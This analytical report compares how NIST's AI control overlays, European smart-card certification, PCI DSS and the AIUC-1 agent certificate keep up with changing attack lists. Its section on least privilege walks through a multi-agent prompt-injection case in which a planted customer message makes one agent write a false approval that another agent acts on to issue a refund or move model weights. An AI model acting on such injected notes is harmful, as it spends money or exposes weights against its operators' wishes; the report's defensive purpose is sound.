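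An overlay adapts the catalog for one use and can add or remove controls, change their wording, fill in parameters and provide new guidance. It may be stricter or looser than the baseline, and any interested group can write one. NIST introduced overlays in 2013. Ron Ross, the catalog's principal author, gave the example of a military system that lacks the storage for full security logs in combat, according to AFCEA's *NIST Releases Latest Catalog of Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Systems*. An overlay for combat could leave out the logging controls that such a system can't meet.

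### Slow revisions and quick releases

NIST published the catalog in 2005, Revision 4 in 2013 and Revision 5 in September 2020. It revised the catalog five times in those 15 years, or every three years on average, but about seven years passed between the last two revisions. Six years after Revision 5, NIST has not published Revision 6.

NIST began issuing smaller releases between revisions in 2023. The table compares the two main ones.

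| | Release 5.1.1 | Release 5.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A gap in identity controls, after hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email | A June 2025 executive order that asked for guidance on software updates |
| Comment period | Two weeks, ending October 31, 2023 | Two weeks, ending August 5, 2025 |
| Release date | November 7, 2023 | August 27, 2025 |
| Time from draft to release | About three weeks | 36 days |
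| New material | One control and three enhancements | One control and two enhancements |
| Change to the baselines | None | None |

NIST had traditionally allowed 30 to 90 days for comments, after a long drafting period. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the NIST group responsible for the catalog, told Federal News Network that the new process was for urgent problems and would not mean "changing the catalog day in and day out".

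NIST published Release 5.2.0 six days before the executive order's deadline, which MeriTalk reports was September 2. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page that NIST still updates, shows that the release also revised one existing enhancement and the discussion sections of six other entries. Counting the new control and two new enhancements, the release added or revised text in ten entries, a few percent of the catalog at most. NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) had proposed only the two new enhancements. The new control, on designing systems that keep working during an attack, came later, so NIST had time for a substantial addition even in a five-week process.

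Neither release changed the baselines, which partly explains the speed. Organizations that followed only a baseline had no new requirements to object to, and NIST (2023) let organizations put off adopting 5.1.1. The releases are good evidence that NIST can add advice to the catalog within weeks, but weaker evidence that it could impose new requirements as quickly.

### The AI overlays and their timetable

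NIST announced its project on Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper. In October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The five use cases stayed essentially the same:

- generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
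- predictive AI, such as a system that screens job applicants
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- security controls for AI developers

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines the single-agent and multi-agent use cases almost identically, except that a multi-agent system can also coordinate actions. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components the project will cover. The weights would fit best in the overlay for developers, which will draw on NIST's existing advice on securing model files. NIST's plan therefore probably puts most weight protection and most agent security in separate documents, but within one series and with one set of controls.

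The project is well behind schedule. NIST hoped to issue a first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and a new timetable.

| Step | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public workshop | October to December 2025 | NIST discussed the outline at a workshop on January 14, 2026 |
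| First draft overlay, original plan | Early in fiscal year 2026 | Only the outline, on January 8, 2026 |
| First draft overlay, revised plan | By the end of June 2026 | Not on the project page on October 20, 2026 |
| Drafts of the other overlays | During 2026 and 2027 | None on the project page on October 20, 2026 |
| Final versions of all overlays | 2027, if resources allow | Not yet due |

NIST does not seem to have issued a draft overlay between October 20 and early December either. If that is right, it has issued none in the almost 16 months since the concept paper, and its revised deadline for the first draft passed five months ago.

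Guidance on agents will probably arrive last. NIST plans an introductory volume, then volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents, in that order. The last volume will cover both agent use cases. OWASP and MITRE have recently added more material on agents than on any other subject, so an order based on the speed of change would have put agents near the front. Starting with predictive AI does let NIST test its method on a simpler kind of system.

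NIST finished Release 5.2.0 of SP 800-53 in 36 days, so the catalog's size can't be the main reason for the delay in the AI overlays (COSAiS). That release amended an existing text and had a presidential deadline, whereas the overlays are new documents whose timetable depends on resources. An overlay might still be quick to revise once it exists, but COSAiS provides no evidence of that yet.

### A new attack list before the first overlay

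NIST is separately revising its taxonomy of attacks on AI and defenses against them. It released the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), on November 9, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index of them.

The January outline links each example control to numbered attacks in the taxonomy's 2025 edition. The new edition could therefore replace the outline's list of attacks before NIST publishes even a draft overlay. The new edition also belongs to a different document series, so someone who looks up the outline's reference will find the older edition. If the new edition changes any attack's number or scope, NIST will have to check the links by hand.

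These links still let the overlay's editors find which controls cite an attack when its entry changes, without rereading the whole document. A dynamic reference to the newest taxonomy would keep the links current, but it could change what an overlay covers without anyone reviewing the controls.

The outline also gives an early idea of how much AI changes the controls themselves. Its 11 worked examples all add to the discussion of a control, but none changes the wording of a requirement, and only one suggests a value for a parameter, the timing of vulnerability scans. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, which NIST assumes users already follow, so adopting the overlay would still mean extra work. The outline lists nearly 50 more candidates without adapting them.

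This supports the view in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software. But predictive AI is an easy case, because a program that forecasts machine failures doesn't read strangers' emails or spend money. An overlay for agents may have to change some requirements as well.

### Least privilege in two overlays

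AC-06, Least Privilege, requires an organization to give users and programs acting for them only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The outline applies this rule to services and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving each automated process its own identity and limiting service accounts to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

NIST has not published an agent overlay or a separate overlay for weights. The adaptations below are invented to show how the two might differ.

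| Part of AC-06 | Agent overlay | Weight-protection overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | As in the catalog | As in the catalog |
| Who needs limits | Each agent, separately from the person it works for | Staff, administrators and programs that can reach the weights |
| Time limit on access | Until the task ends, or one hour at most | Until the next review, every 30 days |
| Example in the discussion | An agent that summarizes email can't send any | A service can load the weights to answer questions but can't export the file |
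| Attacks cited | Prompt injection, poisoned memory | Stolen passwords, bribed employees |

Suppose researchers discover a new attack on a company with two agents. The first reads customers' messages and writes notes to a shared memory. The second reads the notes and can issue refunds. An attacker sends a message that makes the first agent write that a manager has approved a refund, and the second agent issues it. Each agent had only the access its task required, so the company followed AC-06 for each one separately.

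NIST would add the attack to its taxonomy if no existing entry covered it. The agent overlay would need a reference to that entry and a new example, and perhaps a rule that an agent can't treat another agent's note as proof of approval. The requirement in AC-06 and the three baselines could stay the same. The weight-protection overlay could too, because neither agent can reach the weights.

The answer changes if the second agent works for an AI company's research team and can copy model files between servers. A false note could then help someone steal the weights. If the weight overlay only required the company to limit each program's access to what its task needs, it would have the same gap as the agent overlay, and its editors would have to add a rule about requests from other agents. If it already prohibited every program from exporting the weights for any reason, the editors might only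 need to add the attack to the list of examples.

Broad limits on access therefore reduce the number of documents that a new attack affects. They can't always reduce it to one, because some programs have legitimate reasons to move weights, and someone has to decide which requests those programs should trust.

### Who looks after the connections

The main advantage of overlays is that both groups of editors use the same controls. An auditor who knows AC-06 can assess an email agent and a weight server with the same basic method, and NIST already publishes assessment procedures for the catalog. The editors of the agent overlay can add an attack without revising the rules on building security or staff vetting. A company can use several overlays together, as NIST intends.

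The shared numbering can be misleading, though. Two companies might both report that they meet AC-06 even if one checks access every hour and the other every month. A customer would know what a company has done only if the report named the overlay and its version.

It is also unclear who should notice when a change in one overlay affects another. Treating NIST's five use cases as separate overlays gives

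5 × 4 / 2 = 10

pairs that might need checking. Adding the SL5 standard, which a different organization maintains, raises the number to 15. Many pairs will have little in common, but someone has to establish that.

NIST's rules for its public collection of overlays only partly ensure that overlays stay current. The *SCOR Submission Process* requires authors to state which version of SP 800-53 they used, how long the overlay will apply and which events may trigger an update. Authors must update an overlay within a year of a new SP 800-53 revision, or NIST will remove or archive it. No such deadline applies when the attack taxonomy or a neighboring overlay changes. Revision 5 dates from 2020, so an overlay written for it in 2021 could still be in the collection without any update.

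An outside group can maintain some of the links between vulnerabilities and controls. In September 2026, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matched 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. That makes up to 51 × 25 = 1,275 pairs of vulnerabilities and frameworks to keep current as both change. The crosswalk can help a company find the controls relevant to a new attack. OWASP can also point out a gap in an overlay, but it has no authority to change the overlay.

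NIST is in a better position to do this for its own series, since it will publish both the developer and the agent volumes. It could name one team to review every new agent attack for its effect on weight protection. For outside overlays such as SL5, a modest solution would be to include new editions of NIST's agent overlay in the required list of events that trigger a review of the outside overlay. That would at least make someone responsible for looking at each new edition.

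## Smart-card certification and PCI DSS: fixed standards that cite changing attack lists

A standard can go longer between editions if it leaves the list of attacks to a separate document. Smart-card evaluators in Europe have worked this way for well over a decade. PCI DSS, the security standard for organizations that handle payment cards, similarly cited OWASP's guidance until version 4 came out in 2022.

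When a standard cites one edition of another document, called a fixed reference, newer editions have no effect until someone amends the standard. A dynamic reference points to whichever edition is current, so the standard's requirements change when the cited document does. NIST avoids some of the problems of dynamic references in FIPS 140 because it controls both the standard and the separate algorithm lists. An AI standards body that relied on OWASP or MITRE for its list of attacks would not have that control.

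### How evaluators score an attack on a smart card

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, have five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). EU law defines a level as the degree of evaluation work done to determine how well a product resists attack (EUR-Lex, 2025). Higher levels generally also require resistance to stronger attackers, much like RAND's levels for model weights.

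Common Criteria evaluators give each attack points for difficulty, called its attack-potential rating. Smart cards, such as bank cards and electronic passports, have their own points table. The current European version is in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

The table divides an attack into two phases. Identification means working out the attack and showing that it succeeds on the card. Exploitation means repeating it on another card, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this with written instructions. Each phase earns points for five factors:

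- **Time:** from less than an hour to more than four months.
- **Expertise:** from a layman to several experts in different fields.
- **Knowledge:** how closely the manufacturer guards the information that the attacker needs.
- **Access:** how many cards the attacker needs, since an attack may destroy some of them.
- **Equipment:** mainly its price, with "standard" equipment costing up to €10,000 and "specialized" equipment up to €200,000.

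Attackers can earn further points in the identification phase if they need special test cards, for example ones that let them bypass some defenses.

Suppose a laboratory finds that it can extract a secret key by firing a laser at a card's chip at the right moment. The points in this hypothetical example come from ENISA's table.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month: 5 | Less than a month: 6 |
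| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than 30 cards: 1 | Fewer than 30 cards: 2 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

The attack scores 18 + 14 = 32 points. If the laboratory can find no easier attack, the card can reach the highest level, as the next table shows.

| Points for the easiest attack | Card resists attackers with this potential | Highest AVA_VAN level |
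|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | 4 |
| 31 or more | High | 5 |

The score can fall even if nobody changes the card or the table. The time and expertise that laboratories needed to develop a new type of attack count toward its score only until a date the certification bodies set. After that date, applying the laser attack to this card might take a proficient attacker less than a week. Time and expertise would each drop from 5 points to 2 in the identification phase, reducing the total to 26. The card would then qualify only for AVA_VAN.4. If suitable lasers also became cheap enough to count as standard equipment, the total would fall to 22, enough only for AVA_VAN.3.

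Assigning the points also requires judgment, because evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out. The manufacturer can challenge their scores, and if the two sides can't agree, the certification body decides.

### Who maintains the list of attacks

The points table and list of attacks come largely from the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), a European expert group. JHAS members come from certification bodies, evaluation laboratories, product developers and users, according to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*. The group grew out of an informal initiative in the smart-card industry. Alain Merle of the French laboratory CEA-Leti explains in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the initiative was meant to help different laboratories reach comparable results.

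ENISA's document describes nine families of attack. One covers physical changes to the chip, and another covers measurements of its power use that can reveal a secret key. Laboratories have to consider at least the examples in the document, then agree with the certification body on which ones to try. ENISA also encourages laboratories to look for attacks not on the list, so a new attack can affect an evaluation before the next edition comes out.

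The public document only outlines each attack. Laboratories have to ask the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and scoring examples. Even the examples JHAS prepared use theoretical chip designs, partly to protect the manufacturers' property, as Thomas Schröder explained for the group in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*.

This confidentiality probably makes manufacturers and laboratories more willing to share what they know. It also prevents outsiders from checking how current the detailed list is or whether the scores are fair. Chip manufacturers belong to JHAS and benefit when an attack on their products gets a high score, which makes the certification bodies' role in the group important.

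The published part changes faster than the Common Criteria, but not very fast. Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria came out in 2006 and was revised several times before its successor, CC:2022, came out in November 2022. The smart-card document was at version 2.9 in Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013), version 3.1 in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), and version 3.2.1 in the Library's 2024 edition.

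The numbering suggests at least four new versions between May 2013 and February 2024 (3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.2.1). That is an average of

129 months / 4 ≈ 32 months

or about 2.7 years per version. OWASP has revised its LLM list almost twice as often. The smart-card scheme therefore shows that a fixed set of levels can work with a changing list, but the public list has not had to change every month. The confidential material may change much more often.

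### What European law does with a new version

The smart-card document and similar texts are "state-of-the-art documents" under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. An annex to the EUCC regulation gives a version number for each one, so the references are fixed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) updated the annex in December 2025.

A new version applies to certifications that start on or after the date the amendment takes effect. Laboratories can finish ongoing evaluations under the old version, because a change partway through could disrupt the work and delay the certificate. The certification report must state which versions the laboratory used, so a buyer comparing two cards can check whether both laboratories worked from the same list.

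The disadvantage is delay, which was about 22 months for version 3.2.1. The Joint Interpretation Library issued that version in February 2024, a group of national certification authorities endorsed the EU edition based on it in March 2025, and the Commission's amendment took effect on December 29, 2025. The delay probably did little harm, since ENISA describes the main changes as a clarification about access to secret information and a reference to a new document. A similar delay would leave a standard that cites MITRE ATLAS about 22 editions behind if MITRE kept to its monthly schedule.

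The smart-card community also uses dynamic references. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* cites the November 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, but the "latest approved version" of the attack-potential document. Because the version must be approved, a draft from the expert group can't change an evaluation until someone with the authority to accept it has done so.

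A new attack can lead to a reassessment of a product with an EUCC certificate, but it does not automatically cancel the certificate. The certification body decides whether the unchanged product still qualifies for it. If the product passes, the body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

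In the laser example, a card with an AVA_VAN.5 certificate would fail a reassessment once the easiest attack scored only 26 points. A buyer who looked only at the EU's broader label might not notice, because Article 4 of the EUCC regulation gives products at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 the assurance level "substantial" and those at AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5 the level "high". The card could therefore drop two AVA_VAN levels and still qualify for a "high" certificate.

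Withdrawing a certificate doesn't fix the cards in people's wallets. ENISA estimates that manufacturers normally replace a generation of cards after about three to five years. Until then, a bank may have to rely on other measures, such as blocking stolen cards quickly.

### The PCI DSS clause on current practice

Version 3.2.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) required developers to address ten groups of common programming flaws. The council noted that the list matched good practice when it published the standard, but that as guides such as OWASP's changed, "the current best practices must be used". An organization could therefore have a new duty without a new edition of PCI DSS.

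An earlier version of PCI DSS, 1.2.1, relied even more directly on OWASP. *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10* (Coates, 2009) quotes a note in that version requiring organizations to use the current OWASP guide. At the time, OWASP was about to present a release candidate of its new web Top 10. Coates explained that the candidate would not change the compliance requirements, but the final list would change them immediately.

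Even this clause was somewhat unclear. It referred to the "OWASP guide", which Coates understood as the Top 10, but OWASP also had a longer development guide. In 2010, Digital Transactions, a payments-industry magazine, reported plans to add other sources of secure-coding advice. By 2018 the note cited OWASP, the SANS CWE Top 25 and CERT as examples. The added sources made organizations less dependent on OWASP but also made the duty harder to define, since the three sources could change at different times and give different advice.

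Version 4 no longer has this note. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PCI DSS Version 3.2.1 to 4.0* (2022) explains that the council combined the ten items into one requirement and described the attacks in more general terms. The current requirement, in the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), covers broad classes such as injection attacks and attacks on access controls, as well as any vulnerability that the organization itself has ranked as high-risk.

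Organizations must use "industry-recognized sources", such as alerts from national computer emergency response teams, to find new vulnerabilities. They no longer have to follow the current edition of a particular guide, but each must still run its own process for keeping up with attacks.

Suppose a shop builds an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can look up their card payments. The 2024 list does not name prompt injection, but it might still count under the requirement's "injection-type flaws", and it would certainly count if the shop had ranked it as high-risk. The shop would then need a defense without waiting for a new edition. But another shop could rank the same weakness as medium and do less about it, and an auditor might accept both rankings if each shop could explain its reasons.

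### The costs of a dynamic reference

When a standard cites the latest version of an outside list, its requirements can change without a vote. Digital Transactions reported in 2019 that the PCI council would hold at least two rounds of comments on every major revision and at least one on every minor revision. Under the 2009 clause, OWASP could change what the standard required by publishing a new list, without comment from the council's members. The council has not given this as its reason for dropping the clause, and may have done so more as part of its general effort to simplify the wording.

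Auditors also need a fixed date for deciding which edition applies. Suppose OWASP publishes a new list on March 1 and an auditor visits on March 8. The company may have spent a year preparing for the old list, and it cannot redesign its software in a week. A standard could avoid this by requiring the edition that was current 12 months before the audit. With OWASP's LLM list, a company would always have at least a year to adapt. With ATLAS, the required edition would change every month, though usually only slightly.

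Whoever writes the list also gains power over people who never agreed to follow it. In the mailing-list discussion *OWASP Top Ten*, OWASP founder Mark Curphey (2005) called PCI's adoption of the list dangerous because inexperienced companies would treat it as a test to pass. Saqib Ali objected that OWASP couldn't require anyone to use its list. Curphey replied that an implied requirement was a real one if there was no credible alternative.

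Curphey's argument is stronger for OWASP's LLM ranking, because practitioners' votes largely determine it and many practitioners work for companies that sell security products. If a certificate required protection against every entry, practitioners could create a market for their employers' products by voting to add an entry. OWASP would then need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than it needs for an advisory list.

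A fixed reference avoids much of this because the standard's own committee has to accept each new edition. The committee could keep the delay short by reviewing only what has changed. Approving a month's new ATLAS entries seems feasible, especially if most resemble older methods. The committee could also reject an entry or give companies more time to deal with it.

### What smart cards have that AI agents lack

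A smart card has a known chip, a limited set of functions and a few ways to communicate with the outside world. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. An agent, by contrast, may read any web page, use dozens of tools and behave differently after its developer replaces the underlying model.

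Under EUCC, a change that may weaken the assurance behind a certificate requires a new evaluation. Replacing an agent's model would probably be such a change. If each evaluation took three months and the developer changed the model every two months, the developer would replace each version before the laboratory finished evaluating it.

Ordinary software already causes some of these problems. A working group at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes specifications for secure chips, is trying to adapt the smart-card ratings to software (GlobalPlatform, 2026). It needs a way to examine large amounts of complex code and long lists of known vulnerabilities in a limited time, and a rule for cases in which evaluators can't demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. The highest Common Criteria levels have so far been most useful for hardware. The EUCC regulation (EUR-Lex) identifies only two product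 groups in which AVA_VAN.4 and 5 are in wide use: smart cards, and devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals.

The points table would also be a poor fit for agents. Suppose an expert spends more than a month developing a malicious message on an ordinary computer, using only public information. The identification phase would score 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Anyone could then copy the message and send it within an hour, which would add only 2 points for equipment:

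(5 + 5 + 1) + 2 = 13

That is below the lowest band, so an agent vulnerable to this message would get no rating, even though an expert spent more than a month developing the attack. Attacks on smart cards score higher partly because each attacker needs cards, equipment and time, while a malicious message can be reused with almost no time or equipment. A table for agents would need other factors, such as how often an attack succeeds and how much damage the agent's permissions allow.

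Smart cards also have a small group of expert laboratories that can share confidential details and compare their methods. A presentation at CARDIS (2012), a smart-card research conference, covered how laboratories qualify for this work and keep their knowledge up to date. A small group makes direct comparisons practical. For example, *Inter-CESTI* (2020), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the participating laboratories, describes a 2019 exercise on hardware other than smart cards, in which all ten laboratories licensed for one national scheme tested the same device.

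AI agents don't yet have an equivalent group, although CAISI's joint work with the UK AI Security Institute on agent hijacking is a step toward one. AIUC-1, an agent certificate revised every quarter, therefore has to rely more on frequent updates and repeated tests. Model weights are more like smart cards. A company can keep them on a limited number of machines with few connections, and an attacker may need months of work, inside knowledge or expensive equipment to reach them. A points system based on time, knowledge and equipment would suit weight theft better than prompt injection, however often either list is revised.

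## AIUC-1: an agent certificate revised every quarter

AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup whose founders include a former Anthropic employee, launched it in July 2025 and aims to update it every quarter. It is a useful test of whether audited requirements can change almost as often as a threat catalog.

AIUC has a large commercial interest in the standard. It writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It also accredits the auditors. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

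The standard has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The security domain includes safeguards against prompt injection, and the society domain includes preventing the use of agents for cyberattacks. No domain deals mainly with model weight theft, so AIUC-1 is in practice a separate standard for applications.

AIUC-1 leads to a certificate and has no graded levels like RAND's. It is therefore good evidence of how fast auditable requirements can change, but weaker evidence of how fast graded ones can.

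### How a company gets the certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorized, describes the process in four steps:

1. AIUC collects the company's policies and technical documents and looks for gaps.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

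This takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. Sensiba, another audit firm, says that the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains.

AIUC helps companies prepare for a test that it also runs. Schellman says its staff assess but never advise, but the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings.

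AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This incentive applies only when AIUC also insures the agent and the policy covers the loss. It would also be weaker if other insurers carried most of the risk.

Neely is more optimistic and expects insurance premiums to change companies' behavior faster than any framework document. But insurers need records of past losses to set accurate premiums. Few prompt injections appear in public incident records, so AIUC may have little data for setting prices.

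### The 2026 releases

The table shows three releases from 2026. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a security vendor's guide, describes the January release, and CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026* provides the April details. The January count and the July figures come from other published reports.

| Release | Requirements changed | Controls changed | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 26 | – | Clearer wording; controls for voice agents |
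| April 15, 2026 | 14 | 23 | Approved interfaces, verified identities, logs of actions, monitoring of third parties |
| July 15, 2026 | 8 | 41 | Two new mandatory requirements for coding agents |

A fourth release would have been due in October, but it is unclear whether AIUC published one on schedule or what it changed.

The April figures combine new items with updated ones, and the counts don't show how many requirements AIUC removed. This makes it impossible to calculate content turnover exactly, but a rough range is possible. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items in the January version. LatticeFlow calls them controls, but they are probably the requirements, since the July release changed 41 controls and only 8 requirements. The three releases made

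26 + 14 + 8 = 48

changes to requirements. If each affected a different requirement, AIUC changed or added nearly all of them in about six months. If the April and July changes fell mostly on requirements that AIUC had already changed in January, the share is a little over half.

Even the lower figure is high compared with ASVS, which OWASP took six years to rewrite. But according to Mindgard, the January release clarified existing requirements, and clearer wording doesn't count as turnover if companies still have to do the same things. So the share of requirements that materially changed could be much lower than half.

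Each release changed fewer requirements than the one before, but the number of changed controls rose from 23 in April to 41 in July. OWASP's list for language-model applications has similarly kept stable headings while its content has grown. Three releases are too few to show that AIUC-1 is stabilizing in the same way.

The April release also gives an idea of how quickly a catalog entry could become an auditable requirement. OWASP's agentic Top 10 listed insecure communication between agents in December 2025. Four months later, AIUC published changes that CraftedTrust links to verified identities and A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with each other. AIUC may have started on these changes before OWASP published its list, so the four-month gap is only suggestive.

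### Old certificates and new requirements

Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts 12 months and that the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months for the company to keep it. Zeltser notes that the certificate itself reflects only the annual audit. The certificate probably refers to the release the auditor used, even after AIUC has published newer ones.

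Schellman's description of the process gives no deadline for certificate holders to meet new requirements. Suppose a company's coding agent was certified on July 1, 2026, two weeks before AIUC added the two mandatory requirements for such agents. The company would have until July 2027 to meet them if new requirements apply at the next annual audit, but only until about October 1, 2026 if they apply at the next quarterly test.

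The difference matters to a buyer comparing two coding agents, because both companies could advertise an AIUC-1 certificate when only one had met the July requirements. AIUC could show the difference by printing the standard's release date on each certificate, much as EUCC reports name the versions the laboratory used.

The annual audit also limits how much quarterly revision can achieve. Suppose AIUC needs three months to write a release and new requirements apply only at the next audit. Just before that audit, the evidence behind a company's certificate could be

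3 months + 3 months + 12 months = 18 months

old. Monthly releases would reduce this to 16 months. Auditing twice a year would reduce it to 12, but companies would have to pay for twice as many audits.

The quarterly tests can respond faster because AIUC can add a newly discovered attack to the next round without changing any requirement, much as smart-card laboratories can test attacks that are not yet on the public list. Fieldguide (2026), a certified company that makes AI for auditors, says the test scenarios come from real incidents. If AIUC adds recent incidents each quarter, an agent could be tested against a new attack within three to six months. The effect would then depend on how many failed tests lead to a company losing its certificate, since requiring regular testing is weaker than requiring a pass.

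A company can also change its agent between tests. If it replaces the underlying model the day after a quarterly test, customers could use the new version for almost three months before AIUC tests it. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results and asking exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company decides which product to submit. It might get an assistant certified that only reads order records, and sell an uncertified one that can issue refunds.

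### Fast decisions and limited authority

AIUC can revise its standard quickly partly because it doesn't need a vote by national standards bodies. It does take advice from outside contributors, including MITRE, Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry group that also contributes. AIUC's consortium of security leaders had over 60 members when Schellman became the first auditor, and KPMG has since put the number above 250. Such a large group may catch many mistakes, but the standard still rests on AIUC's own authority, as Zeltser points out.

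Some contributors are also customers. UiPath, which sells automation software, was a founding technical contributor and arranged for Schellman to audit it, according to Shapefin's *UiPath joins Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company as founding technical contributor*. AI Era's *AIUC-1* lists UiPath and another contributor, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, among the certificate holders. Companies also send experts to ISO committees, but national bodies there can vote down a requirement that suits only a few companies.

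SOC 2, the established audit most similar to AIUC-1, changes more slowly. It covers a service company's general controls, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA proposed an update in late October 2026 and asked for public comments by January 15, 2027. This comment period of about 11 weeks is almost as long as the interval between AIUC-1 releases.

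AIUC-1 also has little legal standing, because no regulation requires it and it lacks the status that World Trade Organization rules give international standards. A law that cited whichever release was latest would have the usual drawbacks of a dynamic reference, and AIUC would have a financial interest in each change, since it sells the tests and the insurance.

There is still a good case for a private standard when no public one is ready. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, a newsletter article whose author discloses membership in the consortium, argues that organizations without a standard have to improvise and usually do it poorly. A company buying an agent in 2026 could not wait for NIST's overlay. An imperfect certificate backed by real tests is probably more useful than a questionnaire that the seller fills in.

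In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of AI business risk (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, and AIUC-1 covers risks specific to its agents. A company can therefore have one review based on two documents that change at different speeds.

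### Who has adopted it

Public announcements and AI Era's list name at least six certificate holders: UiPath, ElevenLabs, Intercom (for its Fin agent), Fieldguide, KPMG and the accounting-software company BlackLine. BlackLine announced its certificate on November 18, 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

Five of the six are described as the first in some category, such as the first Big Four accounting firm or the first voice-AI company. That suggests the market is still young, although there may be more than six because companies don't have to announce their certificates.

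The number of organizations offering audits is growing too. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on November 4, and BSI advertises the certificate in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. BSI is also the United Kingdom's national standards body, but AIUC-1 is still a private standard, not a national one.

Since June 2026, companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security assessments have been able to display the AIUC-1 mark there. This makes certificates easier to find, but the Alliance helped develop the standard, so its recognition is not an independent endorsement.

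### Whether certified agents resist attacks better

There appears to be no independent public evidence that certified agents resist attacks better than similar uncertified ones. The available accounts of the tests come mostly from AIUC, its auditors and certificate holders, all of whom benefit if buyers trust the certificate.

The large number of tests is less reassuring than it looks. UiPath's certification covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios, according to AI Era. Suppose an agent resisted 2,000 attacks without a single failure, and these were a random sample of the attacks it would face in use. With about 95% confidence, the true success rate would then be no higher than roughly

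3 / 2,000 = 0.15%

But attackers choose their messages deliberately. Like CAISI's testers, they can design new attacks for a particular model, and a fixed set of 2,000 scenarios could miss the weaknesses those attacks exploit.

Comparing incident rates wouldn't settle the question either. Companies that apply for a certificate may already take security more seriously than their competitors, so their agents could have fewer incidents even if the certificate made no difference.

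A better study would test the same agents before and after certification, using attacks that neither AIUC nor the agents' makers had seen. It would also test similar agents whose makers had not applied, to separate the effect of certification from general improvements in the underlying models. AIUC's insurance claims could eventually provide evidence too, if AIUC published them along with the number of agents it insured and the losses it excluded.

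## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents and the threat to weights

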